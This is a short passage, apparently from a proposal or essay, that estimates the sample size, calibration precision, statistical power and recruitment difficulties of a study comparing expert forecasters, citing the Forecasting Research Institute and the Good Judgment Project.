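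The 1,600 questions would also be enough for a useful calibration curve. If they were divided evenly into five groups, the standard error for forecasts of 80% would be about four percentage points, after allowing for the clusters.

Recruitment would be the hardest part, since the Forecasting Research Institute's panel began with only 20 people from five leading companies, and employers would have to let their staff take part. The organisers could start with a single round, but with 200 clustered questions it would have 80% power to detect a difference only if it was at least about 0.057. The superforecasters' lead over trained teams midway through the Good Judgment Project's questions was smaller, at 0.045.
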